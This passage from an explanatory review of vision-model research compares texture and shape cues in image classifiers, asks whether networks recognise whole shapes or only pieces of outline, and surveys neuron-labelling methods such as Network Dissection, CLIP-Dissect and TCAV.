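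On everyday photographs, including collections of flowers and pets, shuffling reduced accuracy by far the most. On medical images, the largest loss usually came from removing colour, which makes sense for stained tissue and skin lesions. But the medical collections differed considerably. Filtering texture lowered accuracy on tissue and blood cells but made little difference on retinas and skin. Chest X-rays are already grey, so the greyscale test couldn't affect them. The retina classifier was right on only 58% of the original images, so it had little accuracy to lose and its profile is hard to interpret.

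In remote sensing, the study of the ground from aircraft and satellites, filtering texture caused a large loss of accuracy in all five collections, and so did removing colour, to the researchers' surprise. Shuffling mattered less than it did for everyday photographs. The parts of a crop field don't need to be in a particular place, so a shuffled picture of farmland still looks a lot like farmland.

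A network's earlier training also affects these results. A ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet and then on satellite images lost up to 20% less accuracy when texture or colour was removed, and up to 7% more from shuffling. The broad differences between fields remained.

These comparisons apply the same filter and the same shuffle to images from every field, which avoids one difficulty. But the filter can still remove more useful information from some kinds of image than from others. In a satellite image, for example, a house may be only a few pixels wide, so smoothing could erase the house along with its texture.

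### Are the losses comparable?

The claim that convolutional networks depend more on local shape than on texture requires comparing two alterations. Burgert and colleagues measured how much of each cue their alterations left in the picture. For texture, they measured how much brightness varies within small windows and how much of the image consists of fine detail. For shape, they measured how well the edges and changes in brightness line up with those of the original.

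| Alteration | Texture left | Shape left |
|---|---|---|
| Bilateral filter | 52% | 80% |
| Gaussian blur | 35% | 66% |
| Shuffling, 6 × 6 | 100% | 18% |

The filter removed about half of the texture, while the shuffle removed more than four-fifths of the shape. A network that relied equally on texture and shape could therefore lose much more accuracy from the shuffle than from the filter.

These percentages aren't on a common scale either. When Jiang and colleagues moved a photograph five pixels sideways, the shape measures dropped sharply, although the object was just as easy to recognise. Similarly, if shuffling moves an intact ear to another corner, the measures count its shape as lost. The texture measures can't go above 100%, so they don't count the fine detail that shuffling adds along the cuts.

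Burgert and colleagues tested whether the cuts themselves lower accuracy. They copied the seams from a shuffled picture, in strips two pixels wide, onto the unshuffled original. The basic ResNet-50's accuracy fell to 54% with the seams of an 8 × 8 grid and to 7% with real shuffling. The seams lower accuracy a lot by themselves, but they can't account for the whole loss. Some of their effect may still come from disrupted shape, since a strip drawn across a contour interrupts it.

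Fine shuffling destroys both global and local shape. The fall from 83% with the coarse grid to 28% with the fine one could therefore be partly due to the model having no backup cue left, as when the invented elephant-and-cat classifier loses both of its cues. As an alternative, Burgert and colleagues used patch rotation, which rotates each square in place and so breaks the contours but keeps the rough layout. The results were broadly similar across the three fields.

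The choice of photographs also affects the results. For most of the 16 classes, the researchers used the images that a ResNet-50 had classified most confidently, and they added others by hand for airplanes, knives and ovens. These images probably contain several clear cues, so removing one may reduce accuracy less than it would for an average photograph. The selection also raises ResNet-50's accuracy on the unaltered images. The test on all 1,000 classes makes it unlikely that the selection explains the order of the cues, although that test used the same unequal alterations.

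Burgert and colleagues acknowledge that their alterations weaken a cue without eliminating it, and can leave artefacts that affect a network for unrelated reasons. They add that some training recipes use similar alterations. The modern ResNet-50, for example, was trained on photographs with rectangles blanked out or pasted in from other pictures, which could have prepared it for shuffling. In their human study, people saw each image only briefly and chose from a short list of answers, so the results may not reflect how people normally see.

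Jiang and colleagues tried to put the two kinds of damage on one scale. Their measure describes each picture by simple statistics of its colours and patterns in different regions, without using any of the networks under test. It then finds the combinations of these statistics that best separate the 16 classes in the original photographs. For each alteration, they calculate

$$J = \frac{\text{spread between classes}}{\text{spread within classes}}, \qquad \text{damage} = 1 - \frac{J_{\text{altered}}}{J_{\text{original}}}$$

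If the ratio *J* falls from 2 to 1, the damage is 0.5. The study varied the strength of a blur and of a shape distortion, and compared the accuracy that networks kept at similar levels of damage. All five convolutional networks kept less accuracy under blur, which suggests that they rely more on texture than on shape.

Besides matching the damage, Jiang and colleagues replaced the bilateral filter with Gaussian blur and shuffling with smooth warping. Blur softens contours as well as texture, so part of the loss they attribute to texture may come from shape. Warping leaves no seams and keeps neighbouring parts next to each other. Even before any matching, at one representative setting of each, ResNet-50 kept 64% of its accuracy under blur and 72% under warping, and only one of the five networks did worse under warping than under blur. Much of the reversal therefore seems to come from the new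 alterations.

One weakness of the damage scale is that Jiang and colleagues fitted it to the same 800 photographs that they then scored, using up to 512 numbers per photograph. With so many numbers, a program can separate the classes partly through chance patterns in those particular photographs, which almost any alteration would disturb. They say that their conclusion depends on the alterations, models, images and statistics they chose.

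Neither study settles whether a convolutional network relies more on texture or on local shape. The comparison between people and networks is more reliable, because both saw the same altered pictures. The basic ResNet-50 relies much more than people do on whatever fine shuffling removes.

### Textured squares and circles

In *CNNs Don't See Shape*, a position paper at the machine-learning conference ICML, Kayyam (2026) rejects the conclusion that convolutional networks are not biased towards texture. Kayyam objects that suppressing shape or texture never fully removes it, and so proposes using pictures simple enough to control completely. Each is 28 × 28 pixels and shows either a square filled with stripes or a circle filled with dots, at a random size and position. A network can classify every training picture correctly from the shape alone or the texture alone.

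Kayyam trained four kinds of small network on 5,000 such pictures and tested them in four ways:

- with the usual pairing of shape and texture;
- with the pairing swapped, so that a square contained dots;
- with texture covering the whole image and no shape;
- with a shape whose texture had been neutralised.

All four kinds were nearly perfect on the usual pairing. On the swapped pictures, their answers mostly followed the texture. They also did better with texture alone than with shape alone, so the conflict test and the suppression test gave consistent results.

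Kayyam attributes this to the architecture. Convolutional filters are small, and pooling, a step that summarises each small area in one number, discards the exact positions that make up a global shape. On this view, retraining with altered images changes a network's answers but not its underlying tendency, which returns when the images change. The abstract of the full paper, *Position*, adds that earlier evidence for shape bias typically reflects reliance on local fragments. Burgert and colleagues also found that the networks rely on local pieces much more than on the whole outline, so the two papers are closer than their titles suggest.

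The experiment is weak support for the claim about architecture. One of the four networks was a multilayer perceptron, which has no convolution or pooling and no built-in information about which pixels are neighbours. Kayyam notes that any reliance on texture in this network must come from the data alone. This network also did better with texture than with shape, which suggests that the pictures themselves favour texture.

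Their small size makes this likely. A square 14 pixels wide covers 196 pixels and a circle of the same width covers about 154, so the two differ by only about 42 pixels, all in the corners. Stripes and dots can differ anywhere inside the object. The texture-only test increases texture's advantage by filling the whole image with it.

In *Signal Strength and Noise Drive Feature Preference in CNN Image Classifiers*, Wolff and Wolff (2022) found that the number of pixels a feature covers can determine whether a network follows it. They trained ResNet-18, a smaller relative of ResNet-50, on artificial pictures that each contained two simple features, such as a plus sign and a blue circle. Then they combined features from different classes and recorded which one the network followed. It tended to follow the larger feature, and the preference reversed when they swapped the sizes. With size and variability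 controlled, they found no general preference for colour, shape or texture. Because the pictures were artificial, the results don't show what ImageNet classifiers do, but they are evidence against a preference for texture built into convolution itself.

Kayyam repeated the experiment with textured versions of handwritten digits and items of clothing, which have more varied outlines. These images are also tiny, and texture again perfectly predicted the class during training. The experiments show that small networks can ignore shape, even when it is perfectly reliable, if texture is easier to learn, but not that a large network trained on varied photographs must do the same.

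Changing the architecture can still make a difference. Kayyam's fourth network, a convolutional network in which only a few neurons could be active at a time, had the same training data but followed shape more often on the squares and circles, though not on the digits or clothing. Kayyam therefore recommends more thorough redesigns, including capsule networks, which explicitly represent how parts fit together into a whole. But *Are Capsule Networks Texture or Shape Biased?* reports that several capsule networks did not consistently follow shape more often than ordinary convolutional networks on conflict images.

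## Do models recognise whole shapes or only pieces of outline?

Older convolutional networks recognise silhouettes mainly by short pieces of contour, and scrambling those pieces hardly changes the networks' answers. Some newer transformers use the arrangement of an object's parts, and on one test the best of them perform nearly as well as people. But in two large comparisons from 2026, every network did worse than people when images were reduced to a black silhouette or a broken outline.

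To test whether models recognise whole shapes or only pieces of outline, researchers use pictures that contain little except shape. Ordinary photographs are poorly suited to this because fur, colours and many whole parts remain even when the outline is gone.

### Scrambled silhouettes

Baker, Lu and colleagues (2018), in *Deep convolutional networks do not classify based on global object shape*, tested two early convolutional networks, AlexNet and VGG-19. They began with pictures much like the cat with elephant skin, filling 40 silhouettes with the surfaces of other objects, such as a teapot covered in golf-ball dimples. VGG-19's first choice was the shape's class for five pictures and the texture's class for four. It gave the shape's class a higher probability than the texture's for 14 of the 20 man-made objects, but for only three of the 20 animals. Perhaps a trombone, one of the network's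 best results, has short contours that few other objects share, whereas many four-legged animals have similar curves.

Because texture can override shape information that a network holds, Baker and colleagues also tested networks on images without the objects' usual surface texture. The networks couldn't classify glass figurines or outline drawings, but they classified some solid black silhouettes correctly. This suggested that the networks were using local rather than global shape.

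*Configural relations in humans and deep convolutional neural networks*, a later paper from the group, describes how the researchers tested that idea. They took silhouettes that the networks had classified correctly and altered them in two opposite ways. In one version, they scrambled the object's parts but kept many of its short contours. People identified only 28% of these, while the networks gave the same labels as before. In the other version, they changed the short contours but kept the overall shape. People had no difficulty with these, but the networks no longer classified them correctly.

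Lab Manager's *Can Artificial Intelligence Tell a Polar Bear from a Can Opener?* reports that the ten students in the human test identified 92% of the intact silhouettes and 23% of the scrambled ones when they had one second to look. With unlimited time, they identified 97% and 37%.

The unchanged labels are stronger evidence than the failures. A network might fail on an altered contour just because the contour is unfamiliar, but unfamiliarity can't explain a correct answer to a scrambled silhouette. The network must be using something that survived the scrambling. Baker and colleagues go further and conclude that such networks have no access to global shape at all. This is harder to establish, because they used silhouettes that the networks already recognised, which probably include many objects with distinctive pieces.

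Baker and James Elder used a milder rearrangement in *Deep learning models fail to capture the configural nature of human shape perception* (2022). They cut animal silhouettes in half horizontally, flipped the bottom half and rejoined the two, so that an animal's legs might face the opposite way from its head. This preserves almost all of the contour but changes the overall shape. According to York University's press release, *Study* (2022), people's recognition depended on how the parts fitted together in a way that the networks' did not. SciTechDaily adds that changing the networks' training and architecture to make them more like the brain did not remove the difference.

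Doshi, Konkle and colleagues (2025) point out in *Visual Anagrams Reveal Hidden Differences in Holistic Shape Processing Across Vision Models* that the flip has its own weaknesses. It leaves a symmetrical object unchanged, and black silhouettes can hide small differences in how the parts fit together.

### Two objects from the same pieces

Doshi and colleagues made pairs of pictures from the same 16 square pieces. For example, the pieces form a wolf in one order and an elephant in another. A classifier that ignores the order cannot tell the two pictures apart.

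The pictures come from an image generator that starts with random noise and removes a little of it at each step. At every step, the program runs the generator on the pieces in their original order, with a text prompt for one object, and again on the rearranged pieces, with a prompt for the other. It then puts the second result back into the original order, combines it with the first and updates the picture. The prompts specify a painting in plain black paint on a grey background, which keeps colour and surface much the same across all nine classes.

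A model gets credit for a pair only if it recognises both objects:

$$\text{Configural Shape Score} = \frac{\text{pairs with both objects recognised}}{\text{all pairs}}$$

"Configural" refers to the arrangement of the parts. A model that ignores arrangement might classify both the wolf and the elephant as "wolf". If it made the same kind of error on every pair, it would classify half the pictures correctly but score zero, because a pair counts only when both pictures are classified correctly. Random guessing among nine classes scores 1/81, or about 1.2%.

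The order of the pieces also affects the seams between them, so a model might get information from small patterns that cross a seam. To check this, Doshi and colleagues tested BagNet, a convolutional network that uses only small areas of an image and adds up the evidence from each. BagNet did about as well as guessing, even though some of those areas cross the seams.

The 86 trained models' scores ranged from almost nothing to nearly the human level. The best were all transformers, and none was trained to predict class labels. Some, such as SigLIP and EVA-CLIP, learned from captions, as CLIP did. Others were versions of DINOv2, which learned from images alone, an approach called self-supervised training.

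| Model | Trained with | ImageNet accuracy | Configural Shape Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard vision transformer | class labels | 76% | 24% |
| SigLIP, same size of transformer | captions | 75% | 78% |
| DINOv2, base size | images alone | 84% | 61% |

The exact percentages are consistent with a set of 72 pairs, one for each ordered pairing of two different classes. If so, the standard transformer recognised both objects in 17 pairs, DINOv2 in 44 and SigLIP in 56. With so few pairs, a difference of a few points between two models could easily be chance, but the difference between 17 and 56 is much too large for that.

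The Configural Shape Score is only partly related to shape bias on the cue-conflict images. Across the models, the correlation was 0.64, so either score accounts for about 41% of the variation in the other. Doshi and colleagues also looked at three kinds of training that raised shape bias considerably but raised the Configural Shape Score little or not at all. The first uses photographs repainted in other styles, as Geirhos and colleagues did. The second, adversarial training, uses images with small alterations designed to cause mistakes. The third lets only the most active neurons in each layer pass on their activations.

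A network can therefore move towards "shape" on the conflict images without getting better at using the arrangement of parts. For example, it may be recognising the cat by an ear.

### Silhouettes, broken outlines and shading

The anagram pictures have painted interiors, so a model can recognise parts inside the outline and use their positions, whereas a black silhouette shows only the outer contour. *KI hat gravierende Schwächen beim Erkennen von Formen* (2026), an article in the Swiss newspaper Südostschweiz, describes a study in which Mugihiko Kato, Biyu He and colleagues at New York University compared people with more than 200 networks. They altered 240 pictures from 48 everyday categories to produce silhouettes, patches of texture without an outline, and pictures filled with many small copies of an object, which preserve its inner details but not its usual outline.

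No network reproduced the human pattern of results across all these conditions, and the networks consistently did worse than people on silhouettes. The networks differed widely in architecture and training, so the result doesn't depend on one type of network. However, the comparison doesn't show whether they did worse on silhouettes because they process outlines poorly or because solid black pictures were unfamiliar to them.

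Cutler, Baumel and colleagues (2026), in *Three-dimensional shape cues affect human and artificial recognition systems differently*, found that people were much better than any of the networks tested at naming objects by shape, but that their lead was smaller when pictures showed more than the outer contour. They gave digital 3D models of objects the textures of other objects and produced 120,000 pictures from many viewpoints. Some pictures included shading and attached shadows, the dark areas where a surface faces away from the light.

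The extra cues helped people mainly with unusual views, such as an object seen from an awkward angle, but helped the networks most with standard views. Cutler and colleagues, who tested ResNet-50 and two transformers, ViT-16 and SWIN, argue that people use shading to work out an object's three-dimensional shape, whereas the networks treat it as a surface pattern, much like texture. That would explain the results, but there may be a simpler explanation. People may already have recognised most standard views from the contour, leaving little room for improvement, while the networks may have done so badly on unusual views that shading couldn't help.

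Broken outlines are even harder for networks. In *Contour integration in humans and CNNs*, Herzog, Lonnqvist and colleagues (2026) tested 50 people and 1,038 networks on pictures from 12 categories, such as bananas and shovels. They reduced each object to fragments of its outline, which a viewer has to join up. The fragments were either short line segments, which show the direction of the outline, or dots, which do not.

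Everyone did perfectly on the original colour pictures, but some networks had trouble even with complete outlines. On the fragments, people were right between about 20% and 80% of the time, depending on how much of the outline was visible. Most networks were only slightly above chance at every level, where chance was about 8% because there were 12 categories. People and some networks did better with line segments than with dots, so at least those networks could use the direction of the fragments.

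The participants saw the most broken version of a picture first, then fuller and fuller ones until they could identify the object, so earlier glimpses may have helped them with the fuller versions. This can't explain the whole gap between people and networks, since even the lowest human accuracy, about 20%, was higher than most networks' accuracy. As with silhouettes, the networks' unfamiliarity with such pictures could account for part of their failure.

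### Architecture, training or scale

SigLIP and the standard transformer in the table have the same basic architecture and almost the same ImageNet accuracy, but SigLIP has a Configural Shape Score of 78% and the standard transformer has 24%. Most of the difference must therefore come from their training, so attention alone doesn't make a transformer use the arrangement of parts.

To study how DINOv2 uses attention, Doshi and colleagues restricted it in one layer at a time. When each square could draw only on squares within one or two steps of it, the score fell sharply in the middle layers. When they instead blocked the nearby squares and left the distant ones available, the score barely changed. The standard transformer suffered less from losing its long-range connections, presumably because it used them less. Two steps in DINOv2 cover only 28 pixels, while a full anagram piece is 64 pixels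 wide, so some of these "long-range" connections may lie within a single piece.

*When Models See Wholes*, the follow-up by Doshi, Fel and colleagues (2026), reports that the high-scoring models also preserve information about position into their deeper layers, while the numbers that describe each part come to reflect its surroundings. A model that combines the parts but loses their positions can't distinguish the wolf from the elephant.

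DINOv2's training may encourage this because it rewards the network for producing similar outputs for different crops of the same picture. Matching a crop of a dog's head to a picture of the whole dog is easier if the network represents how the parts belong together. Doshi and colleagues suggest that this consistency across an image is what matters. Training on captions might have a similar effect, since captions usually describe the whole picture.

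The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the training method, because caption-trained models typically also learn from far more images than ImageNet contains, and images from the web include paintings and drawings. The anagrams are pictures of painted objects, so they may resemble the web images more than they resemble ImageNet's. A fair test would compare copies of one transformer trained on the same images with labels, with captions and with neither.

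Training on more images is evidently not enough for every kind of network. Doshi and colleagues tested versions of ResNet-50 trained on about a billion images, and none was among the best models. Higher accuracy on photographs doesn't ensure a high score either, as the standard transformer shows. Herzog and colleagues likewise found that a network's ability to join up contours seemed unrelated to how well it recognised objects in general.

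Architecture probably matters, since no convolutional network reached the top group. This partly supports Kayyam's call for new designs. But the standard transformer scored low, so a design that can link distant parts also needs suitable training.

Experiments with point clouds, which are sets of points marking a surface in space, give more direct evidence about architecture. *Hierarchical abstraction drives human-like 3-D shape processing in deep learning models* (2026) compared people with two networks that recognise objects from point clouds, the Point Transformer and DGCNN. Both networks were about as accurate as people under standard conditions. When the researchers removed points or distorted the local geometry, the Point Transformer became gradually less accurate, as people did, while DGCNN's accuracy fell sharply.

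The researchers then altered parts of the networks to find the cause. The Santa Fe Institute paper *Do deep learning models recognize 3D shapes in the same way humans do?* identifies the critical part as hierarchical abstraction, which means summarising small groups of points and then combining the summaries over larger regions. The finding may not carry over to photographs, because ordinary convolutional networks also combine small regions into larger ones and still do badly on the anagrams.

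### What the name "shape" leaves out

Suppose someone labels an internal feature "bear shape". The feature might respond to a rounded ear or a paw anywhere in the picture, to a head, body and legs in the right places, or to the outer contour as a whole. It might even respond to the bear's three-dimensional form, which shading reveals. An ordinary photograph of a bear contains all of these, so the label would look right whichever one the feature responded to.

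Altered pictures can help show whether a feature responds to a piece of the outline, the arrangement of parts, or the details inside the outline. If the feature responds to an ear or a paw, it should still activate when someone scrambles a bear's silhouette. If it responds to the arrangement of parts, its activation should fall, and it should also differ between two anagram pictures, which arrange the same pieces differently. A feature that depends on the details inside the outline would respond weakly even to an intact silhouette.

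If a feature detects a rounded ear wherever it appears in the picture, "rounded ear, anywhere in the picture" is a more useful name for it than "bear shape". A reader could take "bear shape" to mean the whole outline and expect the feature not to respond to a scrambled bear, but in networks like AlexNet and VGG-19 it probably would.

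## How are parts of a network matched to names from a fixed list?

People label regions of images with words such as "striped", "wheel" or "snow", and a program can then name a neuron by choosing the label whose regions overlap most with the places where the neuron responds. In AlexNet, neurons for texture occur at every depth, while neurons for objects are common only from the third layer on. Some named neurons strongly affect a network's answers. But the standard list of labels has 47 textures and no shapes, so it can't be used to tell whether a network has more neurons for texture or for shape.

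### Comparing a neuron's response with labelled regions

Researchers usually count a whole filter in a convolutional network as one neuron. The filter's activations at different positions form a coarse map of where the pattern it detects occurs in the image.

In *Network Dissection*, Bau, Zhou and colleagues (2017) compared such maps with the labels in Broden, a set of images they assembled from five existing collections. The labels cover 1,197 concepts. Objects, parts and materials have labels for individual pixels, and a program gives every pixel one of 11 colour names. Texture and scene labels apply to the whole image. One pixel can have several labels, so a black patch on a cat's leg counts as "cat", "leg" and "black".

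The method has five steps:

1. Run all the images through the network and record the neuron's activation at every position.
2. Find the threshold that only the highest 0.5% of these activations exceed.
3. Enlarge each map to the size of the labelled image and mark the positions above the threshold as active.
4. For each concept, measure how well the active region overlaps with the labelled region across all the images.
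5. Give the neuron the name of the concept with the most overlap, provided that the overlap is above 0.04.

The measure of overlap is the intersection over union (IoU):

$$\text{IoU} = \frac{\text{positions both active and labelled}}{\text{positions active, labelled or both}}$$

Suppose a neuron is active in 40 cells of a grid, 50 cells are labeled "striped", and 30 cells are both. The union contains 40 + 50 − 30 = 60 cells, so the intersection over union (IoU) is 30/60 = 0.5, which would be an excellent match. If only four cells were shared, the IoU would be 4/86, or about 0.047, and the neuron could still be named "striped" if no other concept had a higher IoU. Bau, Zhou and colleagues found that changing the minimum IoU for a name changed how many neurons got one but not how the networks ranked.

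A low IoU doesn't always mean that the name is poor, because a neuron may respond to only one part of an object. Bau, Zhu and colleagues (2020), in *Understanding the Role of Individual Units in a Deep Neural Network*, describe a neuron named "airplane" whose IoU was 0.09. They used its highest activation in each picture to separate ImageNet's two airplane classes from all the others with 85.6% accuracy, compared with 50% for guessing.

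### Texture and object neurons at each depth

Zhou, Bau and colleagues (2017), in *Interpreting Deep Visual Representations via Network Dissection*, checked the names their program gave to neurons in an AlexNet trained to recognise scenes. People had written short descriptions of the network's neurons for an earlier study, and the researchers kept the neurons whose descriptions other people accepted. For each of these neurons, raters looked at the 15 image patches that activated it most and judged whether the program's name fitted most of them.

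| | Layer 1 | Layer 2 | Layer 3 | Layer 4 | Layer 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All neurons | 96 | 256 | 384 | 384 | 256 |
| Neurons people could describe | 57 | 126 | 247 | 258 | 194 |
| – colour | 36 | 45 | 44 | 19 | 12 |
| – texture | 19 | 53 | 64 | 72 | 23 |
| – object | 2 | 22 | 109 | 127 | 114 |
| Program's texture names accepted | 26% | 58% | 42% | 54% | 39% |
| Program's object names accepted | 0% | 59% | 57% | 65% | 75% |

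Texture neurons make up about a fifth of each of the first four layers and 9% of the last. The share of object neurons rises from 2% in the first layer to 45% in the last.

The program's texture names are much less reliable than its object names in the last layer. Raters accepted 39% of the texture names, but 96% of the descriptions that people had written for the same kind of neuron. So people could recognise the patterns, but the program often chose the wrong word. For example, people described one neuron as "windows", but the program called it "chequered".

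What a network's neurons detect also depends on its training. Networks trained to recognise scenes had more object detectors than networks trained on ImageNet, probably because a scene contains many objects. Networks that learned from images without labels had many texture detectors and few object detectors. One that learned to colour in grey photographs had almost no colour detectors, since its input had no colour.

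A neuron named "dog" responds where there are dogs, but it could be responding to their fur. The table therefore doesn't show that AlexNet's later layers recognise objects by shape. Nearly half of the neurons in the last convolutional layer of this version of AlexNet are object neurons, yet AlexNet classified the cue-conflict images by texture more often than by shape.

Bau, Zhou and colleagues tested whether almost anything in a network would match one of the more than a thousand concepts on their list. They replaced the 256 neurons of AlexNet's last convolutional layer with 256 random mixtures of those neurons. The mixtures hold exactly the same information, and later layers could use them equally well after a corresponding adjustment, but they matched 80% fewer distinct concepts. So, at least in this network, single neurons correspond to things people can name more than random mixtures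 do.

### Combining labels with "and", "or" and "not"

A single label can mislead when a neuron responds to several things. *Compositional Explanations of Neurons* (Mu and Andreas, 2020) combines labels into formulas, such as "(water OR river) AND NOT blue". A program starts with the single concepts that overlap best with the neuron's active region. It adds another concept to each in every possible way, keeps the ten best formulas and repeats. There are far too many formulas to try them all, so the program needs this shortcut, called beam search.

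"Compositional Explanations of Neurons" matched logical formulas of concepts to the 512 neurons in the last convolutional layer of a ResNet-18 trained on scenes. For one neuron, the best single label was "bullring", with an IoU of 0.05. A formula with ten concepts raised this to 0.17 and showed that the neuron responded to many kinds of sports field, including baseball fields and tennis courts but not football fields. Across all the neurons, the average IoU rose from 0.059 to 0.099. Some rise was expected, because a search that allows up to ten concepts can still choose just one if that works best.

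Mu and Andreas inspected 128 of the neurons and their formulas. They judged that 69% had learned a meaningful combination and that 31% responded to at least some unrelated things. Sometimes a formula looked random even though its neuron detected something coherent. For example, "cradle OR autobus OR fire escape" described a detector of vertical rails, for which Broden has no label.

Later work has dealt with three limits of this method. The first is that the formulas describe only a neuron's highest activations. In *Towards a fuller understanding of neurons with Clustered Compositional Explanations*, La Rosa, Gilpin and Capobianco (2023) divide the activations into several ranges and find a formula for each.

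Beam search can also miss the best formula. *Guaranteed Optimal Compositional Explanations for Neurons* (La Rosa and Gilpin, 2025) presents a search that always finds it, within the usual rules for building formulas. Where concepts overlapped, as "cat" and "black" can, 10% to 40% of the formulas from beam search were not the best available. The best formula is only the one that overlaps most with the neuron's activity, so this result doesn't show how many of the earlier names were wrong.

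The most serious limit is that labelling pixels by hand takes a lot of work. *Open Vocabulary Compositional Explanations for Neuron Alignment* (La Rosa and Gilpin, 2025) uses a segmentation model instead. The user writes a list of concepts, and the model marks the regions of an image that match each one. For the highest of five activation ranges, the average IoU was 0.079 with these regions and 0.070 with human labels. The two figures use different regions, so the higher one doesn't mean that the names are more accurate, but the result does suggest that human labels are no longer essential.

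### Choosing from 20,000 words

*CLIP-Dissect* (Oikarinen and Weng, 2022) matches neurons to words without labelled regions. It uses CLIP, a model that scores how well a text fits an image, to score every word on a list against every image in a collection. It then records a neuron's average activation for each image and chooses the word whose scores best match those activations. The usual list is the 20,000 most common English words.

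The choice of word depends mainly on the images that activate the neuron most. In simplified form, the score for a word is

$$\text{score} = \log p(\text{word} \mid \text{this neuron's top images}) - \log p(\text{word} \mid \text{a typical neuron's top images})$$

where *p* is the probability that CLIP gives the word. The second term penalises words that fit almost any image. Suppose that "animal" has a probability of 0.5 for this neuron and 0.4 for a typical one, while "striped" has 0.3 and 0.02. "Animal" scores log(0.5/0.4) = 0.22 and "striped" scores log(0.3/0.02) = 2.7, so the neuron gets the name "striped" even though "animal" is the more probable word.

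CLIP-Dissect named the neurons in five layers of ResNet-50 in under four minutes, while Network Dissection took more than four hours. Oikarinen and Weng tested its accuracy on the network's final layer, where each neuron stands for a known class. CLIP-Dissect named 95% of these neurons correctly when its list contained the 1,000 class names. This is an easy test, because the neurons stand for whole objects and the list contains the exact answers. The names were a good match for 65.5% of 500 randomly chosen neurons.

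Averaging the activations over the image discards their location, which makes it harder to name small parts and simple patterns. *Local-Global Sparse Autoencoders for Multiscale Interpretability in Vision Models* (2026) tested this on 40 object parts, such as a car's side mirror. For each part, the researchers treated its labelled region as the activation map of a neuron that detects the part perfectly, so they knew the right name. CLIP-Dissect named 15 of the 40 correctly, and in 11 cases it named the whole object, such as "car". A method that uses location got more names right and named the whole object less often.

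*Faithful and Stable Neuron Explanations for Trustworthy Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) found that CLIP-Dissect tended to choose more abstract concepts than Network Dissection, though it sometimes identified concepts that Network Dissection missed. Abstract names can hide the textures and shapes that a researcher is looking for. For example, the program might name a neuron "dog" when it responds to fur.

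The images that activate a neuron most may also share something that has nothing to do with the neuron. In *Contrastive Semantic Projection* (2026), several methods named one neuron "trichoscopic close-up", after a technique for photographing hair and scalp. The comparison images had been taken in the same way, so the name wasn't specific to what activated the neuron. Adding comparison images to the naming process slightly improved CLIP-Dissect's average score, but it also replaced a reasonable name for a neuron that responded to hair with an unrelated one.

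The matching also requires a model that has learned the subject of the images, so *Mammo-CLIP Dissect* (2025) replaces CLIP with one trained on breast X-rays and uses a list of mammography concepts.

### Starting with the concept

*Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution* (Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues, 2017) introduces a method called TCAV, for "testing with concept activation vectors". It starts with a concept and looks for a matching direction in a layer's activations, whereas the methods described so far start with a neuron and look for a name.

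To test whether stripes matter for recognising zebras, a user collects pictures of striped things and a set of random pictures. Thirty pictures of a concept can be enough. The network processes both sets, and a linear classifier learns to separate their activations in one layer. The concept activation vector *v* is perpendicular to the classifier's flat boundary and points towards the activations for the striped pictures.

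For each photograph *x* of a zebra, a program calculates whether the zebra score would rise if the layer's activations moved slightly in that direction:

$$S(x) = \nabla h(x) \cdot v$$

Here *h* is the zebra score as a function of the layer's activations, and ∇*h* lists how fast the score rises with each neuron. The TCAV score is the share of zebra photographs for which the answer is positive:

$$\text{TCAV} = \frac{\text{zebra photographs with } S(x) > 0}{\text{all zebra photographs}}$$

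Suppose a layer has two neurons and *v* = (0.8, 0.6). A photograph with ∇*h* = (2, −1) has *S* = 1.6 − 0.6 = 1.0, which is positive, so it counts toward the TCAV score. A photograph with ∇*h* = (−1, 0.5) has *S* = −0.8 + 0.3 = −0.5, so it doesn't count. If 80 of 100 photographs count, the score is 0.8.

Any set of pictures, even a random one, produces a direction, and the zebra score may rise along it by chance. Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues therefore repeat the procedure, typically 500 times, with different random pictures. They accept the concept only if a statistical test shows that the average TCAV score differs from 0.5, the score expected from a meaningless direction. In GoogLeNet, "dotted" had a high score for zebras at one layer but failed this test. Among the concepts that passed, "striped" was consistently the most important for zebras.

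"Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution" also tests TCAV on networks where the answer can be checked. Four networks were trained on pictures of zebras, cabs and cucumbers with a caption printed in each picture, and the share of wrong captions varied between networks. Each network's accuracy on pictures without captions showed how much it relied on the image itself, and the TCAV scores for cabs and cucumbers closely followed that accuracy. Fifty people who looked at heat maps from two of the networks identified the more important cue, image or caption, only 52% of the time, where guessing would give 50%.

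A TCAV score doesn't measure how strongly a concept affects the answer. In the invented classifier that sorted elephants from cats, texture had a weight of 3 and outline had a weight of 2. Raising either one always raises the elephant score, so both would have a TCAV score of 1, as would a feature with a weight of 0.001. Counting only signs also makes the score unstable, because a tiny change in *v* can turn a small positive value into a negative one. *α-TCAV* (Schnoor, Said and colleagues, 2026) replaces the count with a smooth function to avoid this.

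The direction depends on the pictures the user chose. According to *ICON decomposition* (2026), scores can shift substantially with small changes to the examples, and neighbouring layers often give inconsistent results. A concept's score also reflects other concepts that tend to appear with it. If most of the striped pictures show animals in grass, "striped" may partly mean "animal" or "grass". Some extensions reviewed in *On The Variability of Concept Activation Vectors* (2025) change how the direction is found, for example by looking for the one that best tracks the strength of the concept.

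### Does the network use the named neurons?

Network Dissection and CLIP-Dissect show what a neuron responds to, but the network might not use that neuron to classify images. Bau, Zhu and colleagues tested this in a VGG-16 network trained to recognise 365 kinds of scene. They set a neuron's output to zero, left the rest of the network unchanged, and measured how well the network could still tell one kind of scene from all the others.

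For ski resorts, the four neurons that mattered most had the names "snow", "mountain", "house" and "tree".

| Neurons left on in the last convolutional layer | Accuracy for ski resorts (chance 50%) | Accuracy over all scenes (chance 0.27%) |
|---|---|---|
| All 512 | 81.4% | 53.3% |
| All but the 4 most important | 64.0% | – |
| All but the 20 most important | 53.5% | 52.6% |
| Only the 20 most important | 77.7% | 2.1% |

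The other scenes gave similar results. Switching off the 20 most important neurons for a scene reduced its accuracy to 53.0% on average.

The last column helps with an older dispute about neurons that are selective for one class. *Revisiting the Importance of Individual Units in CNNs via Ablation* (2018) discusses an earlier finding that removing these neurons reduced overall accuracy no more than removing others. In the ski-resort experiment, overall accuracy also hardly changed, but the network lost almost all of its ability to recognise one kind of scene.

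The researchers chose these neurons for their effect, then looked up their names. The experiment shows that the neurons matter, but the names could still be inexact. If the "snow" neuron actually responded to any large white surface, switching it off would do the same damage. Mu and Andreas came closer to testing a name by changing the image. One neuron that contributed to the answer "swimming hole" had as its name a formula meaning water that isn't blue. When they coloured the water blue, the network answered "grotto" instead.

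### Reading shape and texture out of each layer

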